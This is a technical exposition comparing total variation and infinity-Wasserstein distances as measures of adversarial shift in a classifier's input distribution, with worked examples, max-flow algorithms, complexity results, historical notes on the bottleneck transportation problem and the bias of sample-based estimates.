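# Total variation and infinity-Wasserstein distance as measures of adversarial shift in a classifier's inputs

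## What the two distances measure

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to a message, or the name of an object to a photograph. Developers usually test a classifier on data from the same source as its training data, which lets them estimate how often it errs on data of that kind. This estimate is much less informative once an adversary alters the inputs. Changes to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image classifier mislabel it.

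An adversary who alters a classifier's data changes the distribution of inputs and labels from the clean distribution, P, to a shifted distribution, Q. Total variation distance (TV) and infinity-Wasserstein distance (W∞) both measure the gap between P and Q. TV is the share of the probability that has to move to turn P into Q, while W∞ is the farthest distance that any of the probability has to move. An adversary can make either distance large while keeping the other small, so a guarantee against shifts with a small TV may give no protection against an attack with a small W∞, and vice versa.

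### From altered inputs to a shifted distribution

Researchers usually describe an adversary by how far it may move a single input. They choose a metric, which assigns a distance d(x, x′) to every pair of inputs, and a radius ε, the greatest distance the adversary may move each input. For photographs, the metric could be the Euclidean distance between their pixel values or the largest change to any one pixel.

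Applying the adversary's rule to every input turns the clean distribution P into a shifted distribution Q. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) uses a map that sends each pair (x, y) of an input and its label to (x*, y), where x* is the point within the adversary's reach on which the classifier does worst. Applying the map to a pair drawn from P gives a draw from Q. Because x* depends on the classifier, so does Q, and two classifiers with the same clean data can face different shifted distributions.

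A map sends identical inputs to the same output, so an adversary who wants to alter one in fifty copies of an input has to choose at random. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) allows this by using a Markov kernel, which assigns each pair of input and label a probability distribution over replacements. The adversary draws a replacement from that distribution. The replacement must still lie within radius ε of the original input with probability one.

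Either kind of attack produces a coupling of P and Q, a table π(z, z′) of how much probability went from each point z to each point z′. The amounts that leave each z add up to P(z), and the amounts that arrive at each z′ add up to Q(z′). In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare P and Q to two piles of sand and a coupling to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other.

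Conversely, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) notes that a coupling which never moves probability beyond the adversary's reach describes a randomized attack. The adversary moves an input from z to z′ with probability π(z, z′)/P(z). P and Q usually have many couplings, though, and the one the adversary used need not be the one that moves inputs the least. TV and W∞ are both defined by minimizing over couplings, but they measure movement differently.

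### Three shifts of one small distribution

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the metric is the absolute difference between them. All the inputs are harmless, so the classifier makes a mistake whenever it flags one as harmful. It flags any value of 4.5 or more, but no clean input is that large, so the clean error is 0.

| Distribution | Where the probability lies |
|---|---|
| Clean distribution P | 0.5 on 0, 0.3 on 2, 0.2 on 4 |
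| Shift A | 0.5 on 1, 0.3 on 3, 0.2 on 5 |
| Shift B | 0.48 on 0, 0.3 on 2, 0.2 on 4, 0.02 on 12 |
| Shift C | 0.48 on 1, 0.3 on 3, 0.2 on 5, 0.02 on 12 |

In shift A the adversary moves every input up by 1. A map is enough for this, and the radius is 1.

In shift B, the adversary moves 2% of the total probability from 0 to 12 and leaves the rest unchanged. No map can do this, because half of all inputs are at 0 and a map must move all of them or none. The adversary needs a random rule that moves each input at 0 to 12 with probability 0.02/0.5, or 4%.

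Shift C combines the two: 2% of the probability goes from 0 to 12 and the remaining 98% moves up by 1.

### Total variation

The usual definition of TV begins with events. An event is any set of input-label pairs, for instance all those whose input is 4.5 or more. P and Q each give the event a probability, and TV is the largest gap between the two that any event shows. When there are finitely many points, two other formulas give the same number:

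- TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events B, of |P(B) − Q(B)|
- TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, with the sum running over all points z
- TV(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings π, of the probability that z ≠ z′

The three definitions of total variation give the same value. Some points have more probability under Q than under P (a surplus) and others have less (a deficit). Both distributions sum to 1, so the total surplus equals the total deficit, and each is half the sum of absolute differences. The surplus points form the event with the largest gap, because dropping one of them or adding a deficit point narrows it, and that gap is the total surplus. A coupling can leave at most the smaller of P(z) and Q(z) at each point z, so the whole deficit has to move. The rest can stay where it is while the deficits are sent to the surpluses in any order.

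Kuhn and colleagues also prove the equivalence for general spaces. They derive the second form by treating TV as a φ-divergence, which is an average over P of some function of the ratio Q(z)/P(z). For TV, the function is half the distance of that ratio from 1. Points to which P gives no probability need an extra term. The third form is an optimal transport problem, where the aim is to find the coupling that minimizes the average of a function of the starting and ending points. Here the function is 1 if the points differ and 0 if they are the same.

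TV counts all moved probability equally, however far it moves. Shift B has a small TV (0.02), and would have the same TV if the 2% had moved to 5 or to 12 million. Shift A has the largest possible TV, 1, because P and Q have no point in common. Its TV would still be 1 if the adversary had moved each input by a thousandth. TV is therefore a poor description of attacks that alter every picture slightly, because it is 1 whenever no altered picture is also a possible clean picture, even if the alteration is faint.

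### The infinity-Wasserstein distance

W∞ replaces the flat price with distance. Every coupling has a longest move, and W∞ is the longest move in the coupling whose longest move is shortest:

W∞(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings π, of the greatest distance d(z, z′) over which π moves any probability

On continuous spaces, the greatest distance is an essential supremum, the smallest length that moves exceed with probability zero. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) gives an informal version that uses a map and takes the maximum distance it moves any point. This version fits shift A well, but shift B needs the one with couplings.

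W∞ can also be written in terms of events, a form Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Givens and Shortt (1984). For an event B, let B_r be the set of all points within distance r of B. Then W∞ is the smallest r for which Q gives B_r at least as much probability as P gives B, for every event B, or P(B) ≤ Q(B_r).

If an attack moves no input farther than ε, then W∞(P, Q) is at most ε, because pairing each input with its attacked version gives a coupling that moves nothing farther than ε. Pydi and Jog also prove the converse. If, for each label, the shifted distribution of inputs is within W∞ distance ε of the clean one, then some random rule that moves inputs by at most ε produces it. An adversary who moves individual inputs by at most ε can therefore do the same damage as one who picks any distribution within W∞ distance ε for each label.

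W∞ can, however, be smaller than the longest move the adversary made. In shift B the adversary moves some probability a distance of 12, but W∞ is 8, because a relay through 2 and 4 produces the same Q with no move longer than 8. Someone who sees only P and Q cannot tell which moves the adversary made.

The name comes from a family of distances. The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p of at least 1, is

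W_p(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings π, of (Σ π(z, z′) d(z, z′)^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the Wasserstein distance Wₚ is the average distance that probability mass moves under the best transport plan. Larger values of p give more weight to long moves. Wₚ never decreases as p grows, and its limit is W∞.

The direct plan for shift B shows how the amount of probability moved matters less as the order p increases. The plan moves 0.02 of the probability over a distance of 12, so its value at order p is 12 × 0.02^(1/p). That is 0.24 at order 1, about 1.7 at order 2, about 8.1 at order 10 and about 11.5 at order 100. As p grows, 0.02^(1/p) tends to 1, as it would for any other positive share, so the value tends to 12. An adversary who moved one input in a million from 0 to 12 would produce the same W∞ as shift B.

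The infinity sign in W∞ refers to taking the longest move across all inputs, not to the norm used to measure each move. That length can be Euclidean distance or the largest change to a pixel, among other metrics. TV needs no such choice because it depends only on whether two points are the same. TV is a fraction between 0 and 1, whereas W∞ has the units of the chosen metric and doubles if all distances double.

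### Two kinds of neighbourhood

In practice nobody knows Q in advance, but a developer can set a limit on its distance from P and consider every distribution within that limit. These distributions form an ambiguity set, and the choice of distance determines what kind of adversary the set describes.

Under a TV limit of ρ, the adversary can replace up to a fraction ρ of the probability with anything. Kuhn and colleagues connect the set of distributions this allows to Huber's contamination model in statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the samples comes from an arbitrary source. Under a W∞ limit of ε, the adversary can change every input, but by no more than ε.

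A TV limit of 0.05 allows shift B but not shift A, and a W∞ limit of 1 does the opposite. Both limits exclude shift C, which makes both distances large even though 98% of its probability moves only a short way.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines both TV and W∞ through couplings. It distinguishes local perturbations, such as small pixel-level changes, from global ones, such as a change in the population that the data describe. W∞ suits local perturbations, and TV suits global ones. A shift is "global" in this sense because the affected inputs can end up anywhere, even if there are very few of them.

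### Why labels stay with their inputs

P and Q are distributions of inputs together with labels, so the metric also has to say how far apart two pairs with different labels are. A common answer is infinitely far:

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) uses this metric with Euclidean length, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses it with a range of norms. Under this metric, a coupling that changes the label of any positive share of the probability has an infinite longest move, so if W∞ is finite, some coupling gets from P to Q by moving only inputs.

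The rule matches what the adversary can do, since editing a spam message does not stop it from being spam. If relabelling counted as a small shift, the adversary could also create errors without changing any input, by changing the label of a correctly passed file to harmful.

Tu and colleagues use a metric that puts different labels a finite distance apart; with two classes, a difference in label can add 1 to the distance between two examples. Their attack never changes a label, so the Q it produces still lies within the adversary's radius of P. But at a radius of 1 or more, the ambiguity set also contains distributions in which the classifier gets every example wrong, so a bound on the error over that set is useless.

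Giving label changes an infinite transport cost excludes any change in the mix of labels. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which deals with fairness between groups, works with a Wasserstein ambiguity set in which every distribution has the same proportions of labels and of a sensitive attribute as P. In real traffic, these proportions change. If harmful files rise from 10% to 11% of all files, W∞ is infinite, even though nobody has altered a file. Label errors fall outside the set for the same reason.

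The rule also assumes that the original label stays correct after the move. Suppose an adversary redraws a handwritten 3 until everyone reads it as an 8. Under Q the image still has the label 3, so a classifier that answers 8 counts as wrong. The definition of W∞ doesn't prevent this, so the radius has to be small enough for the labels to stay correct.

TV needs no special rule for labels. The same input with two different labels makes two different points, so relabelling 1% of the data produces a TV distance of 0.01, the same as moving 1% of the inputs somewhere else. Wasserstein distances don't have to treat points with different labels as infinitely far apart. Mehrabi and colleagues set that distance to infinity to keep the presentation simple, and say that their results extend to metrics that permit label changes. Aolaritei and colleagues treat the label as another coordinate of the data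 point, which makes sense when the label is a quantity such as a price or a temperature, but less sense when it is a class name.

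## Computing both distances over a finite set of inputs

If P and Q each give probability to finitely many points, where a point is an input together with its label, a computer can find both distances exactly. Computing TV takes one pass through the points. Computing W∞ takes longer because the program has to try several limits on how far probability can move and solve a network flow problem for each.

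### Total variation in one pass

To compute TV, list every point that has some probability under P or Q, subtract P(z) from Q(z) at each one, and add up the positive results:

TV(P, Q) = Σ max(0, Q(z) − P(z))

This sum is the total surplus. In *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) add up the deficits instead, which gives the same number. They note that the running time grows linearly with the number of points. The list has to include the points of both distributions. A program that went through only the points of P would miss the 0.02 at 12 in shift B and return a TV of 0.

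Here is another small example, with four inputs on the number line that all have the same label:

| Input | P | Q | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

The positive entries in the last column add up to 0.2, so TV is 0.2. Q exceeds P at points 1 and 3, and the event {1, 3} attains this gap, since it has probability 0.6 under Q and 0.4 under P. Adding point 2 would not change the gap, because P and Q agree there.

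The same event gives the best rule for telling P and Q apart. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose P or Q, draws one point from the chosen distribution, and asks an observer which distribution it came from. The observer does best by answering Q if the point is in the event and P otherwise, which is right 60% of the time in this example. No rule can be right more often than ½(1 + TV). This bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) uses it to prove limits on algorithms. The bound is 51% for shift B and 100% for shift A.

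A coupling that attains TV leaves as much probability as possible where it is and shares out the rest in proportion:

- π(z, z) = min(P(z), Q(z))
- π(z, z′) = (deficit at z) × (surplus at z′) / TV(P, Q), for z ≠ z′

In the four-input example, 0.8 of the probability stays in place, 0.1 moves from 0 to 1, and 0.1 moves from 0 to 3. The formula does not take distance into account, but doing so would not help here. Only the input 0 loses probability, so every coupling that moves just 0.2 must move some of it from 0 to 3.

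### Two conventions, a factor of two apart

Some authors leave out the ½ and define total variation as Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, which is twice the value used here and runs from 0 to 2. Both versions have the same name and often the same symbol. A value above 1 must come from the version without the ½, but a smaller value could come from either, so the reader has to find the definition or check the value given for two distributions with no point in common.

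The difference matters when a number computed under one convention goes into a formula written for the other. The probability of any event changes by at most TV under the half-sum convention, and by at most half of TV under the full-sum convention. Suppose a developer computes 0.02 for shift B with the half-sum, then halves it because the formula was written for the full sum. The developer would conclude that the error can rise by at most 0.01. The error of the classifier from the earlier example rises by 0.02, because that classifier flags the harmless inputs at 12.

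### Why merging inputs can only lower TV

Developers often group inputs into bins before comparing distributions, for example by rounding a measurement or reducing a photograph to a few features. The TV between the binned distributions is never larger than the TV between the originals. This result, called the data processing inequality, holds because every event about bins is also an event about the original inputs, so binning leaves fewer events to maximize over.

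A surplus and a deficit in the same bin cancel in the TV sum. With the bins {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the two distributions in the four-input example become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), and TV drops from 0.2 to 0.1. With the bins {0, 2} and {1, 3}, no bin contains both a surplus and a deficit, so TV stays at 0.2.

Binning can hide a shift completely. If bins of width 2 start at 0, shift A moves each input within its own bin, so binning reduces TV from 1 to 0. The classifier that flags values of 4.5 or more still misclassifies 20% of the inputs, because its threshold lies inside the bin that contains both 4 and 5. Binned TV can therefore be safely used to bound the error only if the classifier gives the same answer for every input in a bin.

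Binning can raise or lower W∞, but by no more than the width of one bin. Replacing an input with the midpoint of its bin moves it by at most half that width, and this happens to the inputs of both distributions.

### Product distributions over many coordinates

Even a linear running time is impractical when the number of points is very large. An input with 100 yes-or-no features can take 2^100 values, or about 10^30. The simplest distribution on such inputs is a product distribution, in which the features are independent and feature i equals 1 with probability p_i. It is completely described by 100 numbers, so one might hope to compute the TV between two such distributions from these numbers without going through all the points.

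The TV between two product distributions can't be computed from the TVs of their coordinates alone. Some other measures can be computed this way. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two product distributions is the sum of the divergences between their coordinates. If each of two independent features equals 1 with probability 0.5 under P and 0.6 under Q, each coordinate has a TV of 0.1 and the pair has a TV of 0.11. If the probabilities are 0 and 0.1 instead, each coordinate still has a TV of 0.1, but the pair has a TV of 0.19.

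Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that computing TV exactly between two product distributions is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions. A fast algorithm for this TV would also give a fast way to count the assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula, as *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) explains, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The group's earlier *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) shows that the problem stays this hard even when the coordinates of one distribution have at most three different probabilities between them.

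The proof turns a counting problem into two TV computations. The problem is to count the points x whose probability P(x) exactly equals a given number v. This is hard because it includes the problem of counting the subsets of a list of integers that multiply to a given target. For v below 2^(−n), where n is the number of coordinates, the argument runs as follows:

1. Build two product distributions whose TV equals the sum of P(x) − v over all the points where P(x) is greater than v.
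2. Add one more coordinate to both. It equals 1 with probability ½ + β in the first distribution and ½ − β in the second, where β is tiny.
3. Compare the two TVs. The extra coordinate does not change what a point contributes if P(x) differs from v, but every point with P(x) = v now adds 2βv.
4. Divide the difference between the TVs by 2βv, which gives the count.

A similar construction works for larger values of v. The proof sets β = 2^(−3nm), where m is the number of binary digits in each p_i, so the argument relies on computing TV to a very large number of digits and doesn't rule out good approximations.

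Random sampling easily gives an estimate of TV when P and Q are far apart. When TV is very small, an estimate with a fixed margin of error can't be used to distinguish it from 0, so researchers look for algorithms that come within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, however small it is. (This ε is a tolerance, not the adversary's radius.) *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo, Jerrum and Wang, 2022) gave a randomized algorithm that does this for all product distributions. A deterministic one followed in 2024, but its running time grows as TV shrinks. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) removed that dependence. For n coordinates with q possible values each, Fu's bound on the number of operations is about qn(n/ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 yes-or-no features and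 a tolerance of 10%, that is 2 × 10^14 operations, so the result is more important as a proof that the problem is tractable than as a practical algorithm.

Real features are seldom independent. A mixture of product distributions allows some dependence by picking one of k components at random and then drawing the features independently from it. Fu's method also covers mixtures, but its running time grows exponentially with k. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with k. The algorithm processes the coordinates one at a time, and after each one it keeps a small weighted sample of partial inputs, together with their probabilities under every component. Later coordinates will multiply these probabilities by factors not yet known, so the sample has to preserve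 the sum of absolute values for every possible weighting of the components at once. Lewis-weight sampling achieves this with a sample of manageable size.

*On Approximating Total Variation Distance* also shows that even approximating TV to within a multiplicative factor is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, in which each feature may depend on a few others. All these algorithms start from formulas for P and Q, so a developer who has only samples also faces estimation error.

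### W∞ as a series of flow problems

W∞ is the smallest t for which some coupling turns P into Q without any move longer than t. A maximum-flow algorithm determines whether such a coupling exists for a given t, and searching over t then gives W∞.

1. List the distances d(z, z′) from every point z of P to every point z′ of Q, and sort the distinct values.
2. Choose one of these values as the threshold t.
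3. Build a network of pipes. A source feeds each point z of P through a pipe of capacity P(z), and each point z′ of Q drains into a sink through a pipe of capacity Q(z′). Between z and z′, put a pipe of unlimited capacity if d(z, z′) is at most t, and no pipe otherwise.
4. Find the largest flow from the source to the sink.
5. If the flow is 1, it is itself a coupling with no move longer than t, so W∞ is at most t. If the flow is less than 1, no such coupling exists and W∞ is greater than t.
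6. Try other thresholds until the smallest one with a flow of 1 is clear. That threshold is W∞.

The search needs to check only the listed distances, because the network changes only when t reaches one of them. Raising t only adds pipes, so once the maximum flow reaches 1, it stays at 1.

At t = 0, the only edges between the two sides connect each point to itself, and each carries the smaller of P(z) and Q(z). The probability that the flow does not carry equals the total variation distance, so one program can compute both distances.

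In shift B, the flow at t = 0 carries 0.98 and leaves 0.02 behind, so the TV is 0.02. The distances on the list are 0, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12. Thresholds of 2 and 4 don't increase the flow, since no clean input is within 4 of the point at 12. At t = 8 a pipe opens from 4 to 12. The leftover probability is at 0, which still has no pipe to 12, but a maximum-flow algorithm can reroute 0.02 of the probability at 4 to 12 and replace it with the 0.02 from 0. The flow is now 1, so W∞ is 8.

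Points with different labels are defined to be infinitely far apart, so no edge in the network joins them. The problem therefore splits into a smaller one for each label, and W∞ is the largest of the answers.

### Checking an answer by hand

To confirm a value of W∞, one needs a coupling that moves no probability farther than that value and a proof that every coupling moves some probability at least that far. For the proof, one can use the event form of W∞, which implies that W∞ is greater than t if some set B has more probability under P than its neighbourhood B_t (every point within distance t of B) has under Q.

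Such a set exists whenever the flow at t is less than 1. Bansil and Kitagawa (2020), in *W∞-Transport with Discrete Target as a Combinatorial Matching Problem*, derive this from Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for every member of one group to have a partner in another. Their program tests every subset of Q's points, so it needs about a million tests for 20 points and about 10^15 for 50.

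A maximum flow gives such a set without enumeration. The search starts from the points of P that still have unsent probability. It follows every open pipe forward to points of Q, then follows every pipe that carries flow back to the points of P that feed them, and repeats until it reaches no new points. Let B be the set of all points of P reached. Every point of Q within distance t of B must be full, since otherwise the flow could have been larger, and all the probability it holds came from B. So B has sent exactly Q(B_t) and still has some probability left, which means P(B) is greater than Q(B_t).

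Edmonds and Fulkerson (1970), in *Bottleneck Extrema*, state the certificate in a form that directly gives a lower bound on W∞. Suppose I is a set of points of P and J is a set of points of Q such that P(I) + Q(J) is greater than 1. The points of Q outside J then have total probability less than P(I), so every coupling moves some probability from I to J, and its longest move is at least the shortest distance between the two sets. Their theorem guarantees that the largest bound obtained this way equals W∞.

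| Pair | TV | W∞ | Sets I and J that rule out a smaller W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and shift A | 1 | 1 | {0} and {1, 3, 5} |
| P and shift B | 0.02 | 8 | {0, 2, 4} and {12} |
| P and shift C | 1 | 8 | {0, 2, 4} and {12} |
| Four-input example | 0.2 | 1 | {0} and {1, 2, 3} |

In the last row, the two distances come from different couplings. A coupling with no move longer than 1 must move at least 0.4 of the probability, twice the TV. One that moves exactly 0.4 sends 0.2 from 0 to 1, 0.1 from 1 to 2 and 0.1 from 2 to 3. So the row doesn't mean that a fifth of the probability moves and none of it moves farther than 1. The row for shift C also doesn't show that most of the probability moves by only 1. The share left behind at thresholds above 0 would show this.

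### Samples of equal weight and inputs on a line

Often P and Q are two samples of n inputs each, and every input has weight 1/n. A coupling can split an input's weight among several destinations, but splitting isn't needed to minimize the longest distance that weight moves. If we multiply all the weights by n, every capacity at the source and the sink becomes 1, and a network with whole-number capacities always has a maximum flow in whole numbers. Such a flow pairs each input in one sample with one input in the other. W∞ is therefore the smallest value, over all such pairings, of the longest distance within a pair. Computer scientists call the problem of finding the best pairing bottleneck matching.

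The problem comes up in topological data analysis, which summarizes the shape of a data set as points in a plane and compares the summaries by matching their points. Fasy (2009), in *Persistence Diagrams and The Heat Equation Homotopy*, uses the symbol W∞ for this distance and reports that, for n points, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a matching for one threshold in time proportional to n^2.5. The search over thresholds adds a factor of log n. For points in the plane, Efrat, Itai and Katz reduced the running time to about n^1.5 by using the geometry to avoid listing all the pairs. Fasy reports two further logarithmic factors for their method, whereas Sheehy and Sheth (2020), in *Sketching Persistence Diagrams*, report one. For 10,000 points, n^2.5 is 10 billion and n^1.5 is a million. The speedup does not carry over to photographs, which have thousands of coordinates.

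When inputs are single numbers, such as risk scores, no search is necessary. Sort both samples, pair the smallest with the smallest, the second with the second and so on, and take the largest gap. Sorting works because uncrossing never hurts: if x₁ ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y₂, then pairing x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ gives a longest gap no greater than the other pairing does. For unequal weights, the same idea uses quantiles. Let F_P⁻¹(u) be the value below which a share u of P lies. Then

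W∞(P, Q) = the largest value of |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| for u between 0 and 1

The four-input example can be treated as ten equally likely inputs under each distribution. Sorted, they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 under P and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 under Q. When the inputs are paired in order, four of the ten pairs differ, each by 1. In shift B, the largest gap is in the top 2%, where P has the value 4 and Q has 12. With several labels, the formula applies to each label separately.

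### Climbing through thresholds or bisecting them

A program can search the sorted list of distances by starting with the shortest and moving up one at a time until the flow reaches 1. It can also use bisection, testing the middle distance and discarding half of the remaining list each time.

Climbing the sorted list of distances solves one flow problem for each distance up to W∞, while bisection solves about log₂ of the list's length, wherever W∞ lies. But climbing starts with easier problems, because a small threshold allows few pairs of points and so gives a small network. Bisection starts with a threshold that may allow half of all pairs. Climbing can also reuse the flow it has already found, since a flow allowed under one threshold is allowed under every larger one.

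Whether it is better to bisect the sorted list of distances or to climb it one distance at a time from the smallest depends on how many distances are equal. Pixels on a 64×64 grid form 16.8 million pairs but have at most 2,080 different distances between them. Two samples of 4,096 photographs also form 16.8 million pairs, but their distances generally all differ. For those samples, bisection requires solving about 24 flow problems, while climbing requires about 17,000 if W∞ is a thousandth of the way up the list. A compromise is to try the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th distances, and so on, until the flow reaches 1, and then bisect between the last two distances tried. This avoids the largest networks when W∞ is small.

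### Timings on greyscale images

Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, published a climbing method with detailed timings. They write each flow problem as a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the amounts η(z, z′) to move between points no more than t apart:

maximize Σ η(z, z′), with at most P(z) leaving each z and at most Q(z′) arriving at each z′

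They call the smallest t at which the maximum is 1 the minimal saturation threshold, and they prove that it equals W∞. A solution that carries all the probability is a coupling with no move longer than t, so W∞ is at most the threshold. Conversely, the coupling that attains W∞ is a solution of the program at t = W∞ and carries all the probability, so the threshold is at most W∞.

Auricchio and colleagues tested the method on DOTmark, a standard collection of greyscale images for transport problems. They treated each image as a distribution over its pixels, with each pixel's probability proportional to its grey value, and measured distances as fractions of the image's side length. They solved the programs with CPLEX, a commercial package, and compared every pair of images within each category. The table gives means, with maxima in brackets.

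| Category | W∞ at 32×32 | Seconds at 32×32 | W∞ at 64×64 | Seconds at 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic images | 0.14 (0.23) | 33 (190) | 0.13 (0.22) | 3,600 (22,000) |
| Shapes | 0.26 (0.43) | 66 (710) | 0.27 (0.44) | 9,800 (67,000) |
| White noise | 0.061 (0.070) | 1.4 (2.1) | 0.032 (0.044) | 43 (88) |

Doubling the side of a classic image from 32 to 64 pixels multiplied the mean time by more than 100, from about half a minute to an hour, because both the number of thresholds and the size of each program grow. At 32×32, a distance of 0.14 is about 4.5 pixels, and only about a dozen different distances between pixels are that short. At 64×64, a distance of 0.13 is about 8.3 pixels, and there are about 30 different distances up to that length. The number of pairs of pixels within that distance grows from roughly 70,000 to 900,000. Shapes take longest, almost 19 hours for the slowest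 pair, because they are black and white with no greys, so their probability has to move farther. At 64×64, the mean distance for shapes is above more than 100 thresholds.

Auricchio and colleagues chose climbing because they expected small distances, and they mention bisection as a possible improvement. Their running times are for one implementation and don't show how much time the problem requires.

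In these experiments a single image is a distribution, whereas for a classifier an image is one point, so a 64×64 image corresponds to a data set of about 4,000 inputs. The times give only a rough idea of how long it would take to compare two data sets of that size, because the distances between photographs are rarely equal.

The published algorithm stops when the share left behind is smaller than a tolerance, because rounding errors can keep the computed flow just below 1. This tolerance can make the computed W∞ wrong. *On the Structure of Optimal Transportation Plans between Discrete Measures* (Auricchio and Veneroni, 2021) gives an example in which P has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and Q has a slightly larger share at 1. W∞ is 1 however small the difference is, but a program with a tolerance of one in a million would return 0 if the difference were one in ten million. With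 samples, a developer can avoid the problem by entering whole-number counts instead of decimal probabilities and requiring a complete flow.

Auricchio and Veneroni also bound W∞ using the ordinary Wasserstein distance W₁, which needs only one linear program. Some coupling that attains W₁ moves at least probability α along every route it uses, so its longest move is at most W₁/α. Here α can be the smallest nonzero difference between a sum of P's probabilities and a sum of Q's. In the four-input example, W₁ is 0.4 and α is 0.1, which gives a bound of 4. The true value of W∞ is 1, and the bound is not useful in this case because no two inputs are more than 3 apart.

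### How old the problem is

Operations researchers solved the problem of computing W∞ between two finite distributions decades ago, under another name. Two later claims are therefore incorrect for finite distributions. Bansil and Kitagawa described their method in 2020 as the first numerical algorithm for computing W∞. Auricchio and colleagues later wrote that computing it was, to the best of their knowledge, "still an open problem", and named only two earlier papers on it, including Bansil and Kitagawa's.

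Garfinkel and Rao (1971), in *The bottleneck transportation problem*, consider a set of supplies, a set of demands with the same total, and a transport time between each supply point and each demand point. The task is to meet all the demands while keeping the longest time on any route in use as short as possible. If the supplies and demands are probabilities and the times are distances, the minimum is W∞. Garfinkel and Rao tested an algorithm that repeatedly improves a complete plan against one that works with thresholds, and the threshold algorithm was far faster.

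Edmonds and Fulkerson described a threshold method in 1970 for a much wider class of problems. It adds the elements of a set in increasing order of weight until those added contain a solution. The transportation problem is one of their examples. There, the method adds routes from the shortest up, and they note that good network-flow algorithms can decide whether the routes added so far are enough. Auricchio and colleagues call this procedure the Climbing Algorithm.

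The version with equal weights is older. Edmonds and Fulkerson trace it to a 1953 RAND report by Fulkerson, Glicksberg and Gross about assigning workers to jobs on a production line. The slowest worker sets the pace of the line, so the best assignment makes the lowest rate as high as possible. Reversing the signs turns this into the problem of making the longest distance as short as possible. Gross published a faster algorithm in 1959, and Garfinkel (1971), in *An Improved Algorithm for the Bottleneck Assignment Problem*, found that a threshold method beat it. Later work dealt with special cases. For example, *A linear-time algorithm for the bottleneck transportation problem* (1999) covers problems with a fixed number of supply points, where the time grows in proportion to the number of demand points.

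Auricchio and colleagues are right that W∞, unlike the other Wasserstein distances, is not the minimum total cost of a flow, so the usual transport software does not return it. Solving a short series of flow problems does give W∞, and their own method works this way.

The recent papers go beyond the old ones in other ways. Bansil and Kitagawa allow P to be continuous, as long as Q has finitely many points. For each threshold distance, they group the possible inputs by which points of Q are within that distance and treat each group as one supply. In their tests, P is uniform on a square, Q has four or seven points, and they find W∞ to within a millionth in 24 rounds of bisection. With N points in Q there can be 2^N groups, so the method suits only small N. Auricchio and colleagues also use their linear programs to find a distribution as close as possible to a given P in W∞ when the probability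 at each point has an upper limit.

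## Estimating the distances from samples

A developer usually has only a data set from each of P and Q. The algorithms for finite distributions still run, because a data set of n inputs defines an empirical distribution, which gives each input probability 1/n. The algorithms then return the exact distance between the two data sets, which can be very different from the distance between P and Q. For example, two data sets from the same distribution usually have positive TV and W∞, although the true value of both is 0.

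### Total variation between two samples

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, two samples share no points, so the TV between them is 1, whatever P and Q are and however large the samples. The same happens in practice with photographs, since two of them almost never agree in every pixel.

When there are finitely many possible inputs, samples do overlap, and the TV between them approaches the true TV as the samples grow. This "plug-in" estimate is too high on average, because choosing the event with the largest gap between the samples favors events whose gaps were widened by chance.

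The bias can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and a developer draws two samples of 1,000 from this one distribution. The true TV is 0. The number of times a given input appears in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and two independent counts of this kind differ by about 1.05 on average. The expected TV between the samples is therefore

½ × 1,000 × (1.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.52

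Taken at face value, this would mean that half of the probability had moved. Even if the developer knew P exactly and sampled only Q, the estimate would average 0.37.

If P and Q are both uniform over the same k inputs, their total variation distance is zero, but the distance estimated from two samples of size n averages about √(k/(πn)) when n is much larger than k. With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 draws from each distribution, this average is 0.056. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3.2 million draws from each. Subtracting the bias doesn't fully correct the estimate, because the bias depends on the true distance between P and Q.

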